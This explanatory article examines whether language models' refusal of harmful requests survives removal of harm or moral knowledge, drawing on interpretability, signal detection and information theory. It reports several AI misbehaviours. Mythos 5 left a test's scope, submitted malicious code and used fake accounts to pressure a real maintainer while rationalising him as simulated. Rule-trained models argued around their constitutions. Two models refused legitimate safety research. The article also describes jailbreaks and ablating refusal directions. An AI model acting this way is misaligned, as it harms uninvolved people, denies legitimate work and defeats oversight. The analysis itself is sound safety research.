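# Whether value-consistent behavior can survive removal of value knowledge in a model

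## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train theirs to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. A person who asks such a model how to poison a relative without leaving traces will normally get a refusal. The same model will also call a poisoning wrong when shown a short account of one. Suppose engineers alter the model so that it can no longer recognize that poisoning is harmful, but it keeps its knowledge of chemistry and English and its ability to follow instructions. The question is whether it would still refuse the request.

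Both answers are plausible. The model may refuse harmful requests because it recognizes the harm, in which case removing that knowledge would also remove the refusal. Or training may have tied the refusal to surface features of such requests, such as the word "poison" or a wish to leave no traces, in which case the refusal could survive. An intact model would behave the same way in both cases, so distinguishing them requires removing the knowledge and testing whether the model still refuses.

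### Knowing a value and being moved by it

The question depends on the difference between knowing what is right and acting on it. A judge who takes bribes knows that bribery is wrong but lacks whatever would turn that knowledge into restraint. In a language model, value knowledge is the information that lets it tell good from bad, harmful from harmless, or permitted from forbidden. Value-consistent behavior is conduct that fits a value, whatever produces it, such as declining harmful requests while helping with harmless ones. Motivation is whatever in the model turns a recognized value into action. Using the term does not imply that the model has feelings.

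People who worry about advanced AI distinguish between knowing human values and acting on them because the distinction helps them identify the danger. A system that learns to predict most of what humans have written will also learn what humans approve of and condemn, since their writing is full of it. Ignorance of human values is therefore unlikely to be a lasting problem in a capable system. They fear a system that knows quite well what people would object to and does it anyway, perhaps using that knowledge to avoid getting caught. If that can happen, a developer can learn rather little about how a model will act by testing its knowledge of ethics.

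The opposite case gets less attention, but it also matters in practice. Developers already remove knowledge of some dangerous subjects from their models. If a model's good conduct depends on knowing what harm is, careless removal could weaken that conduct too. If the conduct survives, something other than the removed knowledge must support it, and developers would want to know what that is before relying on it in unfamiliar situations.

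### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists developed a way of reasoning about questions like this one while studying brain injuries. If an injury impairs one ability and spares another, the finding is called a single dissociation. If a different injury impairs the second ability and spares the first, the two findings together are called a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the usual inference from a double dissociation, which is that the two functions are relatively independent. In the textbook example, damage to Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, impairs producing speech, and damage to Wernicke's area, further back, impairs understanding it.

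Finding only one half of the pair, such as knowledge without good behavior, is weak evidence that the two depend on separate faculties. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, an article on experiments that disturb the brain with magnetic pulses, lists as a possible confound that one task may be less sensitive than the other. The same problem could arise in language models. Answering whether poisoning is wrong is easier than holding back from a harmful shortcut in the middle of a long, frustrating task, so general damage to a model could impair the restraint but not the answer. A model with a single faculty for both could then show knowledge without good behavior.

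Both halves together rule that out, under one assumption. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* sets out a short proof, due to Schmidt and Biafora. Let *C* be a model's score on moral judgment and *D* its score on moral conduct, and suppose that both depend on a single quantity *p*, so that *C* = *f*(*p*) and *D* = *g*(*p*), where neither function ever falls as *p* rises. Take a first altered model with high *C* and low *D*, and a second with low *C* and high *D*. Going from the first to the second, *C* drops, so *p* must have dropped. But *D* climbs, so *p* must have climbed. It cannot have done both, and the single-quantity theory is false. (Whether the two abilities then sit in separate parts is a further matter, since networks without separable parts can produce double dissociations as well, as *Systemic neuropsychology* notes.)

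Applied to values, the possibilities look like this:

| | Value-consistent behavior remains | Value-consistent behavior is gone |
|---|---|---|
| **Value knowledge remains** | An ordinary, well-trained model | Forward direction: **filled** |
| **Value knowledge is gone** | Reverse direction: **empty** | The behavior depended on the knowledge, or the intervention damaged both |

In the forward direction, a model loses the behavior but keeps the knowledge. Researchers have produced this deliberately by removing refusal from models while leaving their moral judgments intact, and it has also happened unintentionally. The reverse direction would need a model that has lost the knowledge and still behaves well. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to test this in full, though several test parts of it. Results in the lower right cell deserve some suspicion because a clumsy operation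 that badly damages the model will produce the same result, whatever the true relation between knowledge and behavior.

### The forward direction in a real test

A recent case of the forward direction comes from a security test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In the worst run, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real software project, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI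 cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of the 43 runs.

During the attack, the model's reasoning described its targets as "personas", as if they were props in the exercise, so it may simply have had its facts wrong. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. They summarized the run up to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the internet was the real one. Starting from each version, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns in some runs, with another program inventing the results of its actions,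 and in others asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

Clarifications about who would get hurt changed Mythos 5's answers but had no visible effect on its conduct. With about four of them in place, it stated more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 in place, it still attacked in every run. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in three of 25 runs.

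Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. Mythos 5 was the most extreme case. The exception was Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, and Järviniemi and colleagues think it probably held back partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested. The size of the gap between answer and action also depends on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap remained in just three models, including Mythos 5.

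Mythos 5 is a real but imperfect example of the upper right cell, knowing without being moved. The behavior was certainly missing. The knowledge is harder to establish, because the answers and the attacks mostly came from separate runs, and a model that can recognize a harm when asked may not be registering it while it works. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the runs with 16 clarifications. As the task went on, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, with no evidence to support the change. It habitually made bad inferences in that direction. For instance, it would notice that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants and conclude that the maintainer must be an AI agent, though plenty of human programmers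 keep such files. The institute's researchers call this motivated reasoning. If they are right, the pull of the task both overrode the model's knowledge of harm and eroded some of it.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Other evidence comes from questionnaires. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that models profess with the ones their choices express. The researchers used ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed, including benevolence, security, achievement and power, and 3,000 Reddit posts in which people asked for advice. Two language models wrote possible responses to each post, one for each value, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options each. In one post, a separated parent was upset that a three-year-old son would meet his father's new girlfriend without prior discussion. The options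 ranged from insisting on being consulted in future to dwelling on how much fun the boy would have.

Ten models from 2024 and 2025 answered these questions, and 47 people each answered a sample of them. Both groups also rated how much each of 40 short portraits in a standard questionnaire was "like me". Across the ten values, the correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a gap between knowledge and action that models share with humans.

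The reading is open to doubt. Each correlation rests on only ten pairs of numbers, one pair per value, which is too few to draw conclusions from the difference between 0.32 and 0.41. A bigger problem is that the average model and the average person agreed almost completely within each instrument (0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the choices). When two such different groups show the same mismatch between instruments, the instruments themselves probably cause some of it. A self-rating is also a poor measure of value knowledge, because a model can understand power without describing itself as power-loving.

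The study's second experiment is more relevant. Four of the models had to pick the option that best fitted a named value, and they were right 88.7% of the time on average, while two human experts scored 91.3% on a sample of 50 questions. The models then had to answer as a person who strongly held that value. Accuracy fell, most of all for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost 3.9% on average and 6.6% on the value of achievement. When the researchers counted only questions on which a model had already identified the right option, the losses reached 10%. So models sometimes recognize the action that fits a value but fail to choose it when told to act on that value. But these are modest losses on a multiple-choice test, and they add little evidence for the forward direction compared with a model that attacks in every run.

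### Inside a language model

Experiments that remove knowledge work on a model's internals, which developers shape in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text, and it acquires most of its knowledge this way. Post-training then uses examples of good answers, ratings and other feedback to turn the predictor into an assistant. Developers usually teach a model to decline harmful requests in this second stage. Value knowledge and value-consistent behavior therefore have largely different origins, which gives some initial reason to think that one could be removed without the other.

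When a model processes text, it turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of processing steps, the layers. Activations are the numbers at some point along the way. They differ with every input, whereas the weights, the settings that training produced, stay fixed. The activations at one layer mark a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and for many concepts researchers can find a direction in that space, a vector along which the point moves further when the text involves the concept. (This is a separate use of the word from the forward and reverse directions in the table.)

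To test whether activations carry a concept, researchers train a probe on them, which is a simple classifier that separates, for example, harmful requests from harmless ones. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Testing for use requires ablation, which means removing some part of the model's workings and observing what changes. To ablate a direction *r*, scaled to length one, researchers replace the list of activations *h* with *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r*, which has no component along *r*. Researchers can also find candidates for removal with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Many features match a concept that a person can name, and researchers can switch them off one at a time.

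Most of the experiments that bear on the question measure refusal, which is when a model declines a request. Refusal is the most studied value-consistent behavior, partly because it is easy to count. Researchers send a model a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones, and record which it declines. But refusal is only part of good conduct. The exercise given to Mythos 5 was legitimate, and the fault was in how the model carried it out, which researchers would have missed by counting refusals. Refusing can also be wrong. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in the safety research.

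## What is removed, what must survive, and a limit on survival

The phrase "value knowledge" covers several kinds of information, and a model could lose one kind while keeping the others. In the earlier example of the person who asks how to poison a relative, a model might know that the topic is a moral one, that poisoning people is bad, that this request would help someone do it, which poisons are hard to trace, and that its developer forbids an answer. What an experiment shows depends on which of these it removes.

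### Five kinds of value knowledge

Moral vocabulary and the category "moral" let a model tell that a text concerns right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, calls this a low bar, and trained separate probes for six areas of morality, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The six directions overlapped only partly (their average cosine was about 0.26, where 1 would mean a single shared direction), so the models had more than just a single general marker for moral text. But these probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones, so comforting a crying child and mocking one both count as moral. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found that sparse-autoencoder features that had seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally". They fired for "The harvest after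 a season of steady rain is morally" almost as strongly as for a phrase about right and wrong.

General evaluation of conduct is the ability to rate one act as better than another, by any standard. Liga and colleagues looked for the components responsible for it in 14 open models. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in a word or two. In some pairs, one phrase was morally better, such as comforting rather than mocking the child. In others, it was more prudent, polite, well made or well reasoned. They tested attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. They ran each model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output from the better phrase, and measured how much the verdict changed. In each model, the ten heads they had identified for moral verdicts accounted for the same share of the effect under the other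 standards. Disabling those ten heads reduced the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39% in 400 scenarios from an existing test. Disabling ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

The category "moral" mattered much less to the verdicts. Liga and colleagues removed the direction associated with moral words in eight smaller models, and in seven of them the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2 to 11%. So a model can lose much of its ability to tell which matters are moral and still judge conduct almost as well as before. If good behavior survives the removal of this category, we learn little about whether the behavior depends on the model's ability to evaluate conduct.

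A model may also rate poisoning as terrible in general but fail to recognize that a question about tasteless garden plants comes from a poisoner. Harm recognition is the model's internal representation of a particular case as harmful. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that models have a direction for harmfulness that differs from the direction for refusing. When the researchers shifted the models' representation of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction and asked whether the request could cause harm, their answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

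Developers most often try to remove factual knowledge of a dangerous domain, such as which poisons are hard to trace. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, filtered documents related to biological threats out of a model's training text. Losing such facts makes a model less able to help, which is different from making it decline. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) tested a model on open-ended questions about hazardous biology after an unlearning procedure called RMU. The model refused 0.4% of the questions and answered 91.2% incorrectly, so it would usually give wrong answers to a toxicologist as well as a poisoner.

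Finally, a model can know its developer's written rules, which need not be moral. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) trained an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, on invented five-rule constitutions, which included a rule to avoid harm and a rule to prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. The trained models almost always followed the cheese preference, and a version whose constitution presented the rules as binding cited that constitution when asked for its reasons. The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. By the end, the models with a constitution answered such requests nearly as often as the original model after the same training. In 92% of these cases, they first argued in their reasoning that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with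 34% for the original model. Knowing the rules seems to have given the models something to argue around, so this is another instance of the forward direction.

### Conditional and unconditional behavior

Refusing harmful requests while helping with harmless ones is conditional behavior, so the model needs some way to distinguish the two. Unconditional behavior, such as always being polite or refusing every request, requires no knowledge of harm. It should survive the removal of that knowledge unless the removal damages something else, so its survival is almost no evidence about how knowledge and conduct are related.

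Whether a behavior counts as conditional depends on the knowledge in question. An agent that always asks permission before deleting a file has to recognize deletions, but not which of them would hurt anyone. Such habits can prevent a good deal of harm, and they are much better candidates than refusal for surviving the loss of harm recognition. They are also cruder, since the agent will ask even about worthless temporary files.

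### Removing a signal and reversing it

Researchers can also change a signal without removing it. AlterRep, a method from *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), can make a model represent a word as inside or outside a relative clause, regardless of the sentence's actual structure. An equivalent method for harm would make the model represent a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse.

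Ablation subtracts the component of the activations *h* along a direction *r*. Subtracting that component twice, *h* − 2(*h* · *r*)*r*, flips its sign instead. The model then still has the whole signal, but it may help the poisoner and turn away someone who wants a bread recipe. This would show that the model uses the signal, but not what the model does without it, which is the question in the reverse direction.

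The two operations also differ in the size of their effects. Liga and colleagues found that in an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2B, removing the direction for moral words or replacing it with the direction for another standard weakened moral verdicts by 9 to 11%. Reversing it weakened them by 19%, about what one would expect if the verdict depended roughly linearly on the component. A study that reports only reversals will therefore tend to overstate how much a behavior would weaken if the knowledge were removed. *MUtE* (2026), a mathematical framework for both operations, links them by requiring that a set of activations and its switched counterpart become identical once the concept has been erased.

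### Measuring discrimination

A test of survival needs a measure that can distinguish a model that still tells cases apart from one that has only become more or less willing to refuse. Psychologists have used signal detection theory to make this kind of distinction since the 1950s. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of a person who sees 25 faces and later takes a memory test with only those 25. Someone who says "yes" to every face scores 100% but may remember none of them, so the test also has to include new faces.

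In the case of refusal, let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(95%) is about 1.64. Discrimination and the criterion are then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The theory assumes that each request produces some amount of evidence of harm inside the model, which refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. *d′* measures how far apart the evidence for harmful and harmless requests lies on average. *c* gives the position of the threshold, and a negative value means that the model refuses readily. Suppose that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and that researchers then remove its knowledge of harm. Three possible outcomes are:

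| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 95% | 5% | 3.3 | 0 |
| After: helps with almost everything | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.6 |
| After: refuses half of everything | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| After: refuses almost everything | 95% | 95% | 0 | −1.6 |

Discrimination is gone in all three outcomes, but a study that counted only refusals of harmful requests would report a collapse in the first and complete survival in the last.

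This worry is realistic because a model's willingness to refuse changes easily. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. Every model had a lower criterion (*c*) when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering (the averages were 0.30 and 0.55). The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on discriminability (*d′*). A similar shift can occur between versions of a model. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents abstain when they should, reports that one generation of DeepSeek's models leaned more toward acting than the previous one, with *c* rising from 0.49 to 0.76. Their *d′* hardly changed (1.27 and 1.32).

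The two measures also cast doubt on a result that seems to show that hazardous knowledge helps a model refuse selectively. Lee and colleagues trained one model to refuse hazardous biology questions, and another to refuse them unless a special marker came first, in which case it was to give the hazardous answer. On open-ended questions, the first model refused 94.7% of the hazardous ones and 48.2% of ordinary virology questions. The second, without the marker, refused 87.9% and 30.1%. That makes the second model more selective by the researchers' measure, one minus the ratio of the two rates. But *d′* is 1.66 for the first model and 1.69 for the second, so they differ almost entirely in criterion (−0.79 against −0.32). In a further experiment with multiple-choice questions, selectivity rose with the amount of hazardous knowledge a model retained. That finding uses the same ratio, which a shift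 in criterion alone can raise, so it leaves open whether knowing the hazardous facts helps a model distinguish hazardous questions from ordinary ones.

*d′* is independent of the criterion only if the evidence follows normal curves with equal spread, which researchers cannot confirm from yes/no answers (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). Rates of 0 or 100% also make *d′* infinite, so researchers adjust them slightly inward. Wixted's version of this correction treats 25 refusals out of 25 as 24.5. If a model refuses all of 400 harmful requests and all of 100 harmless ones, the correction produces a *d′* of about 0.45 even though the two refusal rates are equal, because it changes the rate less for the larger set. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests avoids this problem. Whatever the shape of the curves, *d′* is zero exactly when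 *H* equals *F*, and the limit below concerns that equality.

### What perfect removal rules out

Let *Y* stand for whether a request is harmful, *Z* for the altered activations, and *A* for whether the model refuses or helps. The mutual information *I*(*Y*;*Z*) measures, in bits, how much information *Z* contains about *Y*. It is zero exactly when *Y* and *Z* are independent. Assume that *A* depends only on *Z* and on chance unrelated to *Y*, such as the randomness in how a model picks its words. Then *Y* provides no further information about *A* once *Z* is known, so *I*(*Y*;*A*|*Z*) = 0.

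There are two ways to split up the information that *Y* shares with *Z* and *A* together, and they must give the same total:

*I*(*Y*;*Z*) + *I*(*Y*;*A*|*Z*) = *I*(*Y*;*A*) + *I*(*Y*;*Z*|*A*)

The second term on the left is zero by assumption, and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so *I*(*Y*;*A*) ≤ *I*(*Y*;*Z*). This is called the data processing inequality. If the removal was perfect, *I*(*Y*;*Z*) is zero, so *I*(*Y*;*A*) is also zero. The model's action is then independent of harm, which means it refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often.

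This holds for any model, regardless of its size or training. Even a model with the strongest possible motivation to avoid harm would do no better than an indifferent one, because it would have no information about when that motivation applies. The result also covers proxy cues, which are features that merely correlate with harm. If the word "poison" appears more often in harmful requests than in harmless ones, its presence carries information about harm, and perfect removal must eliminate that information too. Any behavior that remains must be unconditional or depend on something unrelated to harm.

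### What partial removal allows

Most real removals will leave something behind. Suppose that half of the test requests are harmful, and let *a* be the accuracy of the best possible classifier that guesses *Y* from *Z*. The model's own behavior provides one such classifier: guess "harmful" whenever it refuses. That guess is right for a share *H* of the harmful requests and 1 − *F* of the harmless ones, so its accuracy is

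½*H* + ½(1 − *F*) = ½ + ½(*H* − *F*)

This cannot exceed *a*, so *H* − *F* ≤ 2*a* − 1. If the best classifier reaches 60% accuracy, the model can refuse harmful requests at most 20 percentage points more often than harmless ones. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) proved the same bound in *Provably Fair Representations* for decisions about people, with group membership in place of harm. They also showed that some decision rule reaches the bound.

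Researchers can also use the inequality to check whether a removal worked. Suppose they report that they have erased the concept of harm from a model, and it then refuses 70% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones. Some classifier on the activations behind that decision must reach at least 70% accuracy, whatever their probe found. The difference in refusal rates is therefore evidence that information about harm survived.

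Even small leaks can matter. McNamara and colleagues also state the bound in terms of information. With balanced classes, perfect knowledge of *Y* is one bit, and a leak of 0.01 bits allows a gap of almost 12 points. The bound limits the gap between the two refusal rates but does not limit *d′*. Refusing 20.5% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones stays within the 20-point limit but gives a *d′* of about 1.75. A model could do this if, after the removal, it still recognized a few unmistakable cases but had trouble telling the rest apart, so a study should report both rates as well as *d′*.

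### When the limit does not apply

Everything above depends on the best possible classifier, but researchers only ever have a probe, usually a linear one. Suppose two numbers in *Z* are each +1 or −1 at random, and a request is harmful exactly when they match. Harm can't be predicted from either number alone, and a linear probe trained in the usual way does no better than chance, but multiplying the two numbers identifies every harmful request. A model's later layers can compute more than weighted sums, so they may well recover what the probe missed.

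*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the same point with intercepted coded messages. In the standard mathematical sense, the messages contain much information about the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code can use none of it. Computation can make this information usable, so the data processing inequality fails if "information" means what a limited reader can extract. We therefore can't conclude anything about the gap in refusals from a probe that scores 50%. McNamara and colleagues warn that this creates a bad incentive, because anyone who wants cleaned data to look clean can test it with a weak learner. Sampling error is also a problem, because a probe that scores 60% on 200 requests could easily have a true accuracy of 67%, which would raise the permitted gap from 20 points to about 34.

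Some methods can guarantee a limit on the accuracy of any classifier. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021), for example, constructs its altered data so that researchers can calculate exactly how likely each value is for each group, and it derives the limit from those probabilities. Researchers can't do this calculation for a language model's ordinary activations. For now, the best they can do is try several strong, nonlinear classifiers and treat the highest score as a lower-bound estimate of *a*.

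The limit does not apply in three situations. In the first, the intervention removed only what a linear probe can detect, which is all that some concept erasure methods guarantee, so the condition *I*(*Y*;*Z*) = 0 is false.

In the second, the model reads the text again somewhere else. At every layer, its attention heads can fetch information from any earlier position. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* locates the harm signal at the last word of the user's instruction and the refusal signal at the very end of the prompt, after some formatting symbols. Editing one position leaves the other untouched. Liga and colleagues found that a classifier could tell which of five standards a phrase involved, with 83% accuracy, from the output of the ten heads they had located. It did equally well on ten random heads, so this information seems to be spread widely. For the limit to apply,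 *Z* has to include everything that feeds into the decision. Checking each position separately is not enough, because two positions can reveal the harm together even when neither does alone, like the pair of numbers above.

The third situation involves new cases, because whether *Z* carries information about *Y* depends on the set of requests. A removal fitted to requests about poisons and explosives might leave a model able to recognize fraud. Errors can also cancel out within a single set. If chemical terms suggest harm in questions from one source and harmlessness in questions from another, the two tendencies may balance across the whole set, but a model tested on the first source alone would still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

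If none of these exceptions holds, a model that has lost all information about harm cannot treat harmful requests differently from harmless ones. This follows from logic, so no experiment could find otherwise, but experiments can still show which kind of knowledge a given behavior uses. Refusal might easily survive the loss of the category "moral", the relevant chemistry, or the developer's rules. It might fail if the model can no longer recognize harm, or continue even then because the model relies on proxy cues that the removal left in place.

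## How refusal depends on recognizing harm

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect the harm, or a cue associated with it, and turn that detection into a refusal. Researchers have traced parts of this process in open models. Most of them altered signals in intact models without removing knowledge, so they did not test whether refusal survives such removal. But their experiments show which kinds of value knowledge refusal depends on, and therefore which losses it might survive.

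Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls refusal. Removing it makes models answer most harmful requests, and adding more of it makes them refuse even harmless ones. The direction came from comparing activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Because a well-trained model refuses most of the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones, this comparison could not show whether the direction represented harm, the decision to refuse, or both.

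### Two signals in two places

In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared the model's activations at the end of the user's instruction with those at the end of the whole prompt, which comes a few formatting symbols later.

The researchers averaged the model's activations for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones, both at the end of the instruction and at the end of the prompt. They then checked which average was closer to accepted harmful requests and which was closer to refused harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmful average and refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless one, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the end of the prompt,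 both results flipped, and the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

The directions for harm and refusal are nearly orthogonal. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is about 0.1, according to the researchers' slides. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a defense for chat models, reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and that the same structure appears in five model families.

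The harm and refusal signals are separate, so one can change without the other. Zhao and colleagues found that retraining a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its harm signal. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusal, suppressed the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. In both cases, the model answered harmful requests even though the harm signal was still present. The researchers used this signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

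### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information about harm in its activations by adding each direction to those activations and observing the model's replies. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a task in which the two would have different effects.

In the reply-inversion task, the model reads a description of something a user wants to do, such as make a cake, and has to answer "Certainly" if it could cause harm and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a model responds to harmful requests with a word like "Sorry" or "No" and to harmless ones with a word like "Certainly".

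With harmless requests, adding the harm direction changed the answer, but adding the refusal direction generally did not. The slides also show the opposite case, in which the user wants to make a bomb and the unaltered model answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harm direction changed this to "No", but so did adding the refusal direction. Adding the refusal direction thus pushed the model toward "No" whether or not that was the true answer, while the harm direction changed the answer in line with how harmful the request would seem.

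A LessWrong commenter, jamies, objected that the researchers' "refusal rate" for this task counts "No" answers to the question about harm, whereas a model that really refused would decline to answer. If adding the refusal direction produces "No", jamies argued, the direction has failed to cause a refusal, which may undermine the claim that it controls refusing. The researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" answers, since the prompt asks for one of two words. They said that the direction is named for its usual effect, and that it may work at a shallow level by making words that mean refusal in the context more likely. Without the forced choice, they expected the model to decline in some cases and still say something like "No" in others.

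This exchange gives more reason to doubt the name "refusal direction" than the result about harm. The harm direction can't simply push models toward agreement, because it also makes them refuse harmless requests when the extra question isn't asked. But the result has not replicated in every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the task in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* and found that adding the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of the same size.

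### Harm and the vocabulary of harm

A direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones may only track their wording. Maruyama and Pace computed harm directions at 39 points in the training of Ai2's open model Olmo 3 7B. They scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). Scores were very high even before training began. For some categories of harm, early scores dropped from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 when a language model reworded the test prompts. The untrained network scored near chance only on test sets in which the harmless prompts were made by editing the harmful ones and keeping their structure.

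*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a test of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model without attention heads, on harmful and benign prompts matched for wording. A classifier that used only surface features scored 0.54, close to chance, while a probe on one of the model's internal components scored 0.95. So the model had information about harm that went beyond the words, but these scores don't show whether its refusals rely on that information or on the words.

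### Driving harm features down

If refusal depends on recognizing harm, weakening the harm signal should weaken the refusal signal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in two chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they identified the 20 features that most influenced refusal. They labeled the features that appeared in all seven lists refusal features (7 in Gemma, 10 in Llama). They labeled those specific to some categories harm features, which probably represent concepts such as violence or drugs.

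They then multiplied the harm features' activations by −3. They measured the refusal features' activations on the formatting symbols at the end of the prompt, where these are strongest, and the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot help with that". As a control, they did the same with random features.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in refusal features, harm features altered | 48% | 51% |
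| Drop in refusal features, random features altered | 5% | 19% |
| Drop in probability of "I", harm features altered | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Drop in probability of "I", random features altered | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Refusal in these models clearly responds to harm features. But multiplying a feature by −3 reverses it rather than removing it. A feature's activation is normally zero or positive, and removal would set it to zero. Multiplying by −3 turns an activation of 2 into −6, which is four times the change that removal would make and puts the model in a state it would never reach on its own. If the effect were proportional to the change, removal would lower the refusal features by only about 12 or 13%. The effect may not be proportional, so the experiment doesn't show what removal would do.

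The way Yeo and colleagues sorted features is also debatable. A feature that represented harm in general would appear in all seven lists, so they would have counted it as a refusal feature. This seems possible, because when Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) labeled the features that recur most widely across types of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, some of them represented harmful requests or illicit content. The drop in the probability of "I" is also only a proxy. Arditi and colleagues used a similar shortcut, but they note that refusal is measured most accurately by letting the model write its full reply.

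Maruyama and Pace found a weaker effect when they subtracted a harm direction at one layer of Olmo. The unaltered model refused about 31% of their mix of harmful and harmless questions. Subtracting the direction lowered refusals only modestly, while adding it made the model refuse far more often, sometimes almost always. They suggest that harm is one of several inputs to refusal, in which case refusal might continue without harm recognition. Alternatively, the model may have recovered the information about harm from other directions or layers, which would mean it never lost harm recognition.

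### Refusal and broader moral knowledge

Refusal could also draw on general moral knowledge, such as what makes an act unfair or disloyal. Reblitz-Richardson investigated this in OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b, focusing on OLMo because Ai2 publishes versions saved throughout its training.

The study represents moral knowledge as a "moral subspace", made up of all combinations of three directions that separate moral from neutral text in three datasets: stories about everyday acts, fables, and short descriptions of conduct. Separating moral from neutral text is an undemanding test, and Reblitz-Richardson's earlier probes used it too. After 1,000 steps of OLMo's pretraining, the subspace's cosine with its fully trained form was already 0.869, and it reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Post-training rotated the subspace once, by about 40 degrees, and then left it in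 place.

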